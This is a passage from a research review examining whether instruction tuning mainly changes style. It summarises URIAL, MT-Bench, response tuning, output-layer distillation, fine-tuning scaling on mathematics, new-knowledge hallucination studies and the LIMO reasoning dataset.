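| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples mattered a lot. Llama 2 7B averaged 3.18 with plainly written examples instead of restyled ones. Retrieving examples to match each question raised the average to 3.72, still well below the score with the three fixed examples. In a smaller human evaluation of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, people called more than 70% of the comparisons ties. In the rest, they chose URIAL's answers about twice as often as the tuned model's for both models.

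Tuning can also make a model worse. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral's tuned version answered no, while its base version with URIAL gave the new name, Meta Platforms. The researchers suggest that the tuned model had forgotten something it learned in pretraining.

These results are good evidence that base models can produce competent, well-organised answers, but weaker evidence that tuning adds nothing else, because two of the six qualities, clarity and engagement, are largely about presentation. Models prompted with URIAL remained weak at coding and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues say tuning may still be necessary for such tasks.

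### A second turn and a stronger benchmark

The researchers who had compared LIMA's examples with the longest ones from Alpaca went on to test URIAL more widely. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to a question and then to a follow-up, on a scale from 1 to 10. They also got access to the base version of GPT-4. Some of the scores were:

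| Model | URIAL, first answer | Tuned, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Only Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B, two of the three base models in the original study, matched their tuned versions on the first answer. Averaged over both answers, the gap between base and tuned versions shrank from 1.7 points for Llama 2 7B to 0.1 for Llama 2 70B. But it was 2.1 points for Llama 3 8B, 2.3 for Llama 3 70B and 2.5 for GPT-4. So a better base model does not necessarily need less post-training to reach its potential, although the gap also depends on how well the developer did the post-training.

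URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions, which probably explains much of its gap with the tuned model on those questions. When Zhao and colleagues extended the same three examples to two exchanges each, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, against 7.73 for the tuned version. Adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's fine-tuning data similarly improved its follow-up answers.

The settings for choosing tokens also accounted for much of the prompt's apparent success. The URIAL tests always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With these settings, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. When the settings allowed more randomness, the base model's answers became much worse, while the tuned model's stayed about the same. A plausible reason is that tuning moves probability away from bad continuations,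 even where it leaves the most probable token unchanged. Sorting positions into unshifted, marginal and shifted misses this change because it uses only ranks. A token that ranks first in both models counts as unshifted, even if its probability is 0.3 in one and 0.95 in the other.

Zhao and colleagues added examples to the prompt from SkillMix, a high-quality set of 4,000, and found that first answers stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples. Choosing examples well was more effective. A search for the best fourth example to add to URIAL raised Llama 3.1 8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more examples raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned model. These gains are somewhat inflated because the search selected examples by their effect on the same benchmark.

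They also fine-tuned models on examples from the same set. On first answers, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well for Mistral with up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving. Llama 3.1 8B needed 2,000 to 4,000 fine-tuning examples to match its best result from 20 to 30 examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning did consistently better on follow-up answers, even though its examples contained no follow-ups. Adding more single-exchange examples to the prompt made follow-up answers worse, eventually worse than the base model's.

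This comparison complicates the corollary that a small set of examples is enough. A few dozen examples in a prompt can work as well as thousands in fine-tuning, which suggests that the model already had most of what it needed for a good first answer. But the model learned something from fine-tuning that carried over to longer conversations, which it didn't learn from prompts containing only single exchanges. A prompt's failure is also weak evidence that an ability is missing, since a better prompt might have worked.

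### Answers without questions, and training on poems

The MT-Bench study tested URIAL with parts of its examples removed. With only the answers, Mistral scored 6.94 on the first turn, almost the same as with complete examples. With only the questions, it scored 5.90, below the 6.52 it got with no examples. Most of the prompt's benefit seems to come from the answers in its examples.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Ordinary instruction tuning makes an answer more probable given its question. In what they call response tuning, they replaced every question in LIMA's training set with an empty string and trained only on the answers. They also tried fine-tuning on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from titles.

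The researchers compare each model on AlpacaEval with the same base model tuned normally on LIMA. They report a win rate adjusted for answer length, where 50% means equal quality, and treat anything above about 10% as a sign of reasonable responses.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's answers without questions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
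| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python functions | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems still gave a recipe when asked for one, and not in verse. The narrow training affected style mainly on requests similar to the training data. Training on chess was the exception, perhaps because its answers are lists of moves with almost no ordinary language.

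To explain response tuning, Hewitt and colleagues proposed that a base model can already match answers to questions but gives all good answers too little probability to produce them. They checked whether

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question}) > p(\text{answer}'\mid\text{question})$$

where answer′ is a good answer to some other, randomly chosen question. This held for 80.4% of pairs in base Llama 2 and 77.4% after instruction tuning. In OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The test is easy in one respect, because an answer to a random question is usually about something else entirely, so recognising the topic would be enough. It therefore shows that tuning doesn't have to teach the link between a question and its subject. It says less about whether a base model can tell a correct answer from a wrong one on the same subject.

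They then removed training altogether. The token-shift result suggests that few tokens change, but, as they point out, deciding which ones to change could still be difficult. So they wrote three rules by hand, combined into a tiny language model, and multiplied its probabilities by those of the base model:

$$p(w\mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)$$

Here $w$ is a possible next token and $x$ is the text so far. The first rule gradually raises the probability that the answer ends. The second raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 tokens, such as "I" and "should", by fixed amounts. The third penalises repetition. None of the rules depends on what the user asked. With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons, up from 2.4% without them.

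This is probably the most direct support for the hypothesis in this group of experiments. Three rules that ignore the question can't contain the knowledge or skill needed to answer it, so the base model must have supplied both. But a 24.4% win rate means the instruction-tuned model did clearly better, and it was a modest opponent, since Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on LIMA rarely beats GPT-4 Turbo.

The pretraining data could also affect how these results should be interpreted. Developers increasingly include instructions paired with answers in pretraining data, and a base model trained on many of them has in effect already had some instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues used OLMo because its developers had not intentionally included such data, and it behaved much like Llama 2. Similar experiments on newer base models without that assurance would be weaker evidence of what models learn from ordinary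 text.

### Recovering a tuned model's answers with hints

The experiments so far measured the quality of answers. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested whether a base model could produce the same answers as its tuned version. They used Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with two sets of open-ended questions, 434 on controversial topics and 50 selected from LIMA.

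Tuned models give less varied answers than base models, and a comparison of Llama 2 with its chat version suggests why. When asked a controversial question several times, the base model mostly answered yes or no, in about 37 words. The chat model usually presented both sides, in about 412 words. It tended to include in one answer the useful points that the base model made in separate answers, and what it left out was mostly unhelpful. This fits the idea that tuning selects and combines what the base model could already say, although combining several views into one balanced answer is arguably a skill and not only a format.

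To recover the chat model's answers, Lake and colleagues gave the base model a prompt with examples of the chat model's answers to other questions. In the strongest version, they also added a summary of the chat model's answer to the question being asked. They measured similarity by reducing each answer to its set of word stems and dividing the number of stems two answers share by the number that appear in either:

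$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two answers by the chat model to the same LIMA question had an average similarity of 0.34. When the base model was given the summary, the best of its five attempts scored 0.33 against the chat model's answer. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers scored 0.36 against each other and the base model's best attempt scored 0.31. The researchers took this as evidence that tuned models don't extend the useful part of what their base models can do.

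The comparison favours the base model because it compares the best of five attempts with an average pair. On the controversial questions, the average attempt scored 0.25. The summary also tells the base model what to say, and expanding a summary is easier than coming up with the content. But even without the summary, the best attempt scored 0.27 when the examples came from similar questions, compared with 0.11 for the base model with no examples. GPT-4 rated those answers 4.41 for helpfulness, slightly above the 4.38 for answers written with the summary and not far below the chat model's 4.78. So the examples alone produced most of the improvement, and the summary mainly made the wording more similar to the chat model's.

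Lake and colleagues argue that if a prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, the model has that capacity. This is reasonable as long as the prompt doesn't supply the capacity, but the more a prompt contains, the harder that is to judge. Later work tries to settle the question by measuring the size of prompts and weight changes in bits.

### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, drew the line between superficial and deep inside the model. A language model's many layers turn the text so far, $x_t$, into a list of numbers, $f(x_t)$. A final matrix, $W$, converts that list into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze all the earlier layers of a base model and trained only a correction, $\Delta W$, to the final matrix:

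$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\, f(x_t)$$

They count as superficial whatever this correction can capture, since it changes how the model selects tokens but not how it processes the text. To avoid adding knowledge from outside, they trained the correction to reproduce the probabilities of the tuned model, a procedure called distillation. They tested the result on school mathematics problems, questions that invite common false beliefs, and prompts meant to produce toxic or harmful answers. The percentages below are correct answers for mathematics, and answers both true and informative for truthfulness:

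| Llama 2 version | Maths, 7B | Maths, 13B | Truthfulness, 7B | Truthfulness, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7 | 6.6 | 34 | 23 |
| Base with URIAL prompt | 4.9 | 17.7 | 41 | 50 |
| Base fine-tuned on LIMA | 5.8 | 11.4 | 42 | 51 |
| Base with new output layer | 14.0 | 22.6 | 66 | 55 |
| Chat | 23.0 | 32.4 | 68 | 71 |

For both sizes combined, the new output layer recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. It recovered all of the improvement on the toxic and harmful prompts, which fits the view that refusals are a surface behaviour. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is only partly superficial.

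In one example, the model has to find the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model just added the three prices per dozen and gave $203. With the new output layer, it worked in steps and got the right subtotals, $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694.

The researchers also compared the base and chat models at each token of the chat model's answer. Even when given the chat model's correct working, the base model's first choice for the opening digit of the total was 8 instead of 6. As in the invented example about 91, the two models could agree on almost every token and the answer would still be wrong.

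The output layer is a rough boundary between superficial and deeper changes, though. In Llama 2 7B, the final matrix has about 131 million weights, so a correction confined to it can still be large. The correction can use any information that the earlier layers have put in $f(x_t)$, so some of its gains could go beyond style. A model may also need changes in its earlier layers just to decide when to use a certain format, so the remaining gap in mathematics and truthfulness may not all reflect new ability. The first problem would overstate the superficial share and the second would understate it, so the 58% is best read as the share this method can reach.

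The table also contains weak evidence that larger models need less help to use what they learned in pretraining. On mathematics, the URIAL prompt recovered about 6% of the chat model's gain for the 7-billion-parameter model and 43% for the 13-billion one. On truthfulness, it recovered 21% and 56%. LIMA's 1,000 examples also recovered a larger share at the larger size on both tests. But the experiment has only two sizes, and the new output layer's share on truthfulness fell from 94% to 67% at the larger size.

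## Mathematics, code and new facts: does performance level off after a few examples?

Most of the evidence that a few examples are enough comes from conversation, where raters favor good style. In mathematics, an answer is right or wrong whatever its style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) measured how models improve on tests with right or wrong answers as the number of fine-tuning examples grows. They concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

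They tested a stronger version of the superficial alignment hypothesis than the original. In their version, a model's knowledge comes entirely from pretraining, and a small number of examples can saturate its performance on a task. In LIMA, Zhou and colleagues had written "almost entirely" and claimed only that a small set of examples could "sufficiently" tune a model. Improvement beyond 1,000 examples therefore counts against the stronger version but not clearly against the original. Vergara-Browne and colleagues complain that critics who test for saturation exploit the terms that LIMA left undefined.

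### Accuracy as the examples increase

Raghavendra and colleagues started from base models in the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families and fine-tuned each on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or until the dataset ran out. They covered four abilities:

- mathematics, with 7,500 school word problems and worked solutions from a dataset known as GSM8K
- questions that take several steps, with 2,700 examples
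- coding, with 10,000 examples
- following detailed instructions, with either 5,000 demanding prompts (Conifer) or 15,000 ordinary ones (Dolly)

One of the multi-step questions asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The model first has to work out that she was Shirley Temple.

For every model and task, they fitted accuracy $P$ to the number of examples $D$ with a power law:

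$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Ten times as many examples multiply accuracy by $10^{1/b}$. For Llama 3 8B in mathematics, $b$ is 7.66, so accuracy rises by about 35% of its previous value. This table applies the same calculation to the other fitted values:

| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35% | 59% | 52% |
| Several-step questions | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Coding | 10% | 14% | 38% |
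| Instructions (Conifer) | 21% | 28% | 26% |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 12% | 16% | 17% |

Performance on mathematics clearly kept improving with more examples. Coding performance nearly levelled off for the two stronger small models, but not for Llama 2. Instruction following, the closest of these tasks to what LIMA tested, also improved slowly with ordinary prompts.

The power law can't hold all the way to 100% accuracy, because $D^{1/b}$ grows without limit while accuracy is bounded. The fit for Llama 3 70B in mathematics passes 100% at about 30,000 examples. The law also gives an accuracy of zero for a model with no fine-tuning, whatever the base model's real score. It has no term for a ceiling, so a good fit shows that performance was still rising within the tested range, but not where it will level off.

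The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. Every run went through its examples three times, so a larger dataset meant more weight updates. Based on the batch sizes in the paper, Llama 3 8B got about 150 updates with 100 mathematics examples and about 1,400 with all 7,500. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training longer. To check whether the models had seen the test questions during pretraining, the researchers tested Llama 3 8B on a newer private set of similar problems, and the trend was much the same.

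### Good style, wrong answers

To compare general and specific training, Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of each task. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose between the two models' answers, using the judging prompt from LIMA.

| | Mathematics | Several-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after LIMA's examples | 14.7% | 21% |
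| Accuracy after task examples | 46.5% | 36% |
| GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model | 84.4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o preferred the task-trained model | 0.24% | 57% |
| GPT-4o preferred neither | 14.2% | 23% |

In mathematics, the judge, GPT-4o, preferred the less accurate LIMA-trained model to the task-trained model on 84.4% of the problems. The task-trained model was right on 46.5%, so on at least 30.9% of the problems GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model even though the task-trained model was right. Both models were right on at most 14.7% of all the problems. GPT-4o therefore preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the problems, assuming that it judged the same answers that the researchers marked.

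The task-trained model had learned to write terse sub-questions and answers, which probably looked worse than a chatty explanation. On the multi-step questions, the judge did favour the more accurate model, although that test had only 100 questions. A preference score can therefore agree with accuracy on one task and contradict it on another, so it is poor evidence of ability.

In the same month that LIMA appeared, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley found a similar discrepancy (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better. Like LIMA's figure, this one counts ties in the model's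 favour.

On tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, the imitation models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. Adding more conversations didn't help. Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, shows the difference between broad and targeted training:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Mixed ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
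| 6,000 questions like the test's, answered by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The style of the imitations became steadily more like ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, base LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the model trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated 57% of the base model's answers as authoritative in tone, and 98% after training. The imitation models also became less toxic, because they copied ChatGPT's refusals of some requests.

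In one example, ChatGPT and the best imitation model both explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms with an overview, a list of points and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right and the imitation model's was completely wrong.

This supports the view that fine-tuning mainly changes style, and Gudibande and colleagues agree that pretraining is the main source of a model's abilities. It also shows a weakness of judging assistants by preference, because crowd workers without expertise or much time missed the errors. The targeted training fits the view about style less well. It raised scores by 5 to 7 points using questions that only resembled those in the test, so it probably helped the models retrieve facts they had already learned.

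### Format errors and reasoning errors

Raghavendra and colleagues then examined the incorrect answers that Llama 3 8B and 70B gave before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100, 1,000 or all of the examples. They used GPT-4o to check each answer for format errors, such as jumping straight to the final answer, and for reasoning errors. In mathematics, it also checked for arithmetic errors. One answer could contain several kinds of error.

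Format errors mostly disappeared within 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the dataset grew. For Llama 3 8B, a linear fit on the number of reasoning errors explained 98% of the variation in total mistakes in mathematics and 99% on multi-step questions ($r^2$ of 0.98 and 0.99). The researchers take this as evidence that models improve by reasoning better and not only by learning the format.

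The correlations alone don't show this. Format errors also correlated with total mistakes, with an $r^2$ of 0.93 in mathematics and 0.83 on the multi-step questions. Each figure comes from only four versions of the model, and quantities that all fall during training will correlate whether or not one causes another. Reasoning errors will also correlate with the total if nearly every wrong answer contains one. In mathematics, the prompt included the fact that the answer was incorrect before the request that GPT-4o look for bad reasoning, which may have encouraged it to find some.

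The better evidence is that thousands more examples still improved the score after the format errors had mostly disappeared. Those gains can't come from learning the layout, but they could still come from making the model use its existing reasoning ability more reliably.

### Do larger models gain more from extra data?

Raghavendra and colleagues report that larger models improve faster as the data grows, but an earlier study of the same mathematics problems found the reverse. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA and Llama 2 models on fractions of GSM8K, from 1/32 of the training questions to all 7,473. Over most of that range, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by a roughly constant number of percentage points, and by fewer points for better models, meaning those with lower pretraining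 loss. Pretraining loss predicted mathematical accuracy more reliably than the number of parameters did.

Both studies used three sizes of Llama 2. In the table, the figures from Yuan and colleagues are measured accuracies, and those from Raghavendra and colleagues come from their fitted curves.

| Llama 2 | Yuan: eight examples in the prompt | Yuan: fine-tuned on the full set | Raghavendra: 100 examples | Raghavendra: 7,500 examples |
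|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14.6% | 41.6% | 10.5% | 21.2% |
| 13B | 28.7% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 36.2% |
| 70B | 56.8% | 63.2% | 43.6% | 81.5% |

In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the smallest model scored 27 points higher with fine-tuning than with prompting, and the largest scored 6.4 points higher. In the other study, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 7,500 added 10.7 points to the smallest model's score and 37.9 to the largest model's.

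Part of the disagreement could come from the choice of measure. By the fitted curves for Llama 3, the same increase in data raises the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 34% to 62% and the 70-billion one's from 53% to 86%. The larger model gained more points and eliminated a larger share of its errors, about 70% compared with 42%. But its accuracy grew by a factor of 1.6, while the smaller model's grew by 1.8. Someone who measured proportional improvement would therefore agree with Yuan and colleagues that better models gain less.

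The question remains open because the gains over prompting in the 2023 study were smaller for Llama 2 70B than for the 7B model on all three measures. The studies also used different baselines. Yuan and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a prompt containing eight worked examples, which already helps strong models a lot. Raghavendra and colleagues tested every model without examples in the prompt, so fine-tuning had to provide the benefit that those examples gave in the other study.

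The training itself probably matters most. With about the same number of examples, Yuan and colleagues reached 41.6% with Llama 2 7B and 63.2% with the 70B model, while Raghavendra and colleagues reached about 21% and about 82%. Differences of 20 points from training choices are big enough to reverse the trend with size.

Both studies have possible flaws. Yuan and colleagues found that their 33-billion-parameter model had overfitted to its training questions, and they warn that training settings and prompts may not be comparable across their models. Raghavendra and colleagues used larger batches for the 70-billion-parameter models, so with 100 examples those models received only about 19 weight updates, compared with 150 for the smaller ones. If that left the large models undertrained on small datasets, their gains from more data would look too large. They also did fewer runs at that size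 because of the cost, so those curves have fewer points.

The two studies' results are mostly consistent on how much data a larger model needs. The fitted curves imply that Llama 3 70B would need about 390 examples to match the score that the 8B model reaches with 7,500, or about 19 times fewer. In the 2023 results, Llama 2 70B did better with eight examples in its prompt than the 7B model did after fine-tuning on the full dataset. Larger models therefore need less data to reach a fixed score. But Yuan and colleagues found that better models need more fine-tuning data to beat their own prompted performance, because they start from a higher score.

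A related experiment by several of the same Alibaba researchers suggests that larger models may also lose their advantage when data is extremely scarce. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics, code and general conversation. They used the full datasets and fractions down to 1/256. Larger models usually outperformed smaller ones given the same data, but the smaller models sometimes did better with the smallest fraction.

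The three abilities needed very different amounts of data. Mathematics improved with more data at every model size. Conversation improved sharply up to about 1,000 examples and then only slowly, which agrees with LIMA, though a chatbot judge assigned the MT-Bench scores. Coding scores rose steadily with more data in the 33-billion-parameter model but moved irregularly in the two smaller ones. Dong and colleagues suggest that the programs in the training data differed from those in the test, and that only the largest model could learn something common to both.

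They also trained models on mathematics, code and conversation together. With a little of each, the mixture did better than training on one kind alone, and larger models gained more from mixing in mathematics and conversation. With the full datasets, the abilities interfered with one another. But about 1,500 conversations were enough to keep the chat score steady, however much mathematics and code they were mixed with. So a small set of conversations can teach a model to respond like an assistant even when most of the fine-tuning data is mathematics and code.

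### Teaching a model new facts

The hypothesis's strongest claim is about knowledge. To test it, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the pretraining data for Llama 3 8B ends. For each event they wrote a direct question and a harder one that combines the event with an older fact. For example, one direct question is which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the harder one is who that artist's father is.

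They compared the base model with a version that they had first fine-tuned on several-step questions about older facts. Then they supplied the events, either by fine-tuning on the direct questions and answers or by putting the relevant event in the prompt. Each cell gives the percentage correct on the direct questions, then on the harder ones:

| | No new information | Fine-tuned on the events | Event in the prompt |
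|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 / 12 | 65 / 37 | 49 / 34 |
| Model first trained on several-step questions | 32 / 27 | 81 / 55 | 86 / 71 |

Fine-tuning added facts, and models could use some of them to answer questions they hadn't been trained on. High scores on the direct questions only show memorisation, because those questions were the training examples. On the harder questions, fine-tuning on the events added 25 points for the base model and 28 for the model trained in reasoning. The researchers conclude that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge, but these gains are nearly equal, and most of the difference between the two models' scores existed before either had seen the events.

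The benefit of the earlier training is much clearer when the event is in the prompt, where the gain was 44 points compared with 22. The training seems to have improved the model's ability to use information rather than its ability to store it. Scores on the direct questions also rose from 8 to 32 before any events were supplied, which is odd if the model had never seen these facts. Some may have been guessable, or may have been in the pretraining data.

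Learning new facts in fine-tuning can damage what a model already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google model. They first estimated which short factual questions the base model could already answer. They put each question into ten different prompts, each with four examples, and had the model answer each prompt 17 times. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

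They then fine-tuned on datasets of fixed size with different proportions of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown ones much more slowly. Its accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. As training continued to 50 passes, it memorised the rest and got worse on questions about facts it had known before. A linear formula describes the relation fairly well:

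$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the dataset made up of known examples that the model has learned, and $u$ is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. If half of the dataset is unknown, the formula gives a score of about 40.6% for a model that has learned only the known half and about 36.4% for one that has learned everything. The measured drop was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

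Training only on unknown facts did far more damage. The model's accuracy on the facts it had known best fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. The harm also spread to other kinds of facts, so that learning unknown locations, for instance, led to more mistakes about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues suspect that the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding, that a newly learned answer becomes more probable even in contexts where it's irrelevant.

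Stopping training early, removing the unknown examples, and replacing their answers with "I don't know" each reduced the damage. With the replaced answers, the model attempted only 56% to 59% of the test questions but got 61.8% of those right, and longer training no longer lowered that accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues say that Meta applied this lesson to Llama 3 by keeping its instruction examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

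They conclude that the evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. The slow learning of new facts supports the claim that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining. But the choice of examples mattered more than it would if fine-tuning taught only a format. Fine-tuning on examples that the base model always answered correctly gave a final accuracy of 40.5%, while fine-tuning on examples it answered correctly only some of the time gave 43.6%. Most of the improvement was on other facts that the base model sometimes answered correctly, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%.

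That improvement is hard to call stylistic, since the answers were only a few words long in both cases. It also doesn't reflect new knowledge, because the test facts weren't in the training set. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model better at retrieving what it had already learned. The size of the harm in an ordinary assistant is uncertain, because the study covers only one model and short factual answers, and 50 passes is far more training than most developers would use.

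### Elicitation that needs a lot of data

Improving a model's retrieval of half-known facts is close to what Lambert describes as post-training. In Interconnects, he compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts the year with a new chassis and engine, then spends months improving the car by changing the aerodynamics and other systems. Pretraining supplies the chassis, and post-training gets more performance out of it.

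He describes this and the superficial alignment hypothesis as names for the same theory. Yet he also calls the hypothesis wrong, because it encourages people to think that post-training affects only a model's style. He argues that a few thousand examples can raise scores on chat tests such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but that those gains don't always carry over to harder abilities, which is why Meta wouldn't train its chat models on LIMA's data alone. He gives about a million prompts as a rough industry norm for good instruction tuning. In one open mathematics project, performance kept improving with up to 14.3 million examples, although he interprets the results as showing that most of the gain came early.

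So elicitation can take many examples. The mathematics curves are much stronger evidence against the idea that a small dataset is enough than against the idea that the base model already had the ability. By Raghavendra and colleagues' fits, Llama 2 70B needs about 600 fine-tuning examples to reach the 56.8% it got with eight examples in a prompt. For that part of the curve, at least, fine-tuning was slowly bringing out an ability that a prompt could bring out immediately. The further rise to about 82% might be more elicitation or new learning, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

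Lambert expects larger base models to absorb more varied changes in post-training. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit more from mixing small datasets. Lambert's best evidence for elicitation is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can achieve more in mathematics than millions of supervised examples.

Yuan and colleagues tried a simpler method with a similar logic. After ordinary fine-tuning, they had each model write 100 solutions to every training question, kept the correct ones that used different equations, and added these to the training data to fine-tune the base model again. The model had written all the added solutions itself, and there were no new questions. Accuracy still rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for LLaMA 7B and from 43.0% to 49.1% for the 13-billion-parameter version. LLaMA 7B reached 49.3% when the solutions came from four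 different models.

Training on its own solutions did not improve the 33-billion-parameter model's accuracy (54.6% before, 54.5% after). Its answers to the training questions were correct about 89% of the time, but it had memorised the questions so well that it produced only 2.8 different solutions for each, while the 7-billion-parameter model produced 5.3. Adding solutions from the smaller models to its own raised its accuracy by about 3 points.

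## Long reasoning from about a thousand worked solutions

On school mathematics problems, accuracy was still rising after several thousand fine-tuning examples. In early 2025, two groups of researchers reported large gains on much harder problems from about a thousand examples. Unlike the earlier examples, each of these paired a problem with a long transcript in which a model tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again. A model that writes out work like this before answering is called a reasoning model. OpenAI popularised the idea in 2024 with o1, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

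Both groups started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and relied heavily on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. It has 30 problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences in the scores below mean little.

### LIMO's 800 problems

In *LIMO* ("Less Is More for Reasoning"), Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out to extend LIMA's result from conversation to reasoning. They first released 817 examples. The results below come from a new set of 800 that they released in July 2025.

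The selection began with tens of millions of mathematics problems. The first filter removed any that a small mathematics model solved within four attempts. The second kept only those that a stronger reasoning model solved one to three times in 32 attempts, which left 2,125 problems.

For each of these problems, they collected solutions from three reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, and scored them with a formula. Length counted for 30% of the score, words such as "check" and "verify" for 20%, tentative words such as "perhaps" for 25%, and connecting words such as "therefore" for 25%. They kept the best-scoring solution to each problem, then the 800 best overall. The ranking therefore favored a way of working, regardless of how much mathematics a solution contained.

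They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on two much larger sets for comparison:

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 | 49.9 |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 32.3 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 58.3 |
| LIMO | 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 45.8 points, but that is LIMO's lead over the NuminaMath model, which did worse than the untuned model. LIMO's gain over the untuned model is 28.2 points. NuminaMath also has conventional step-by-step solutions, so that comparison mostly shows that training on 100,000 examples of the wrong kind can make a model worse. OpenThoughts is a fairer comparison because its solutions are long ones from DeepSeek R1, although it covers code, science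 and puzzles as well as mathematics.

GPQA, one of the ten tests, consists of graduate-level science questions. The model's score on it rose from 48.0 to 70.7 after training on mathematics alone. The model can't have learned the physics or chemistry from LIMO's examples, so this is good evidence that it already had the scientific knowledge but had been using it badly.

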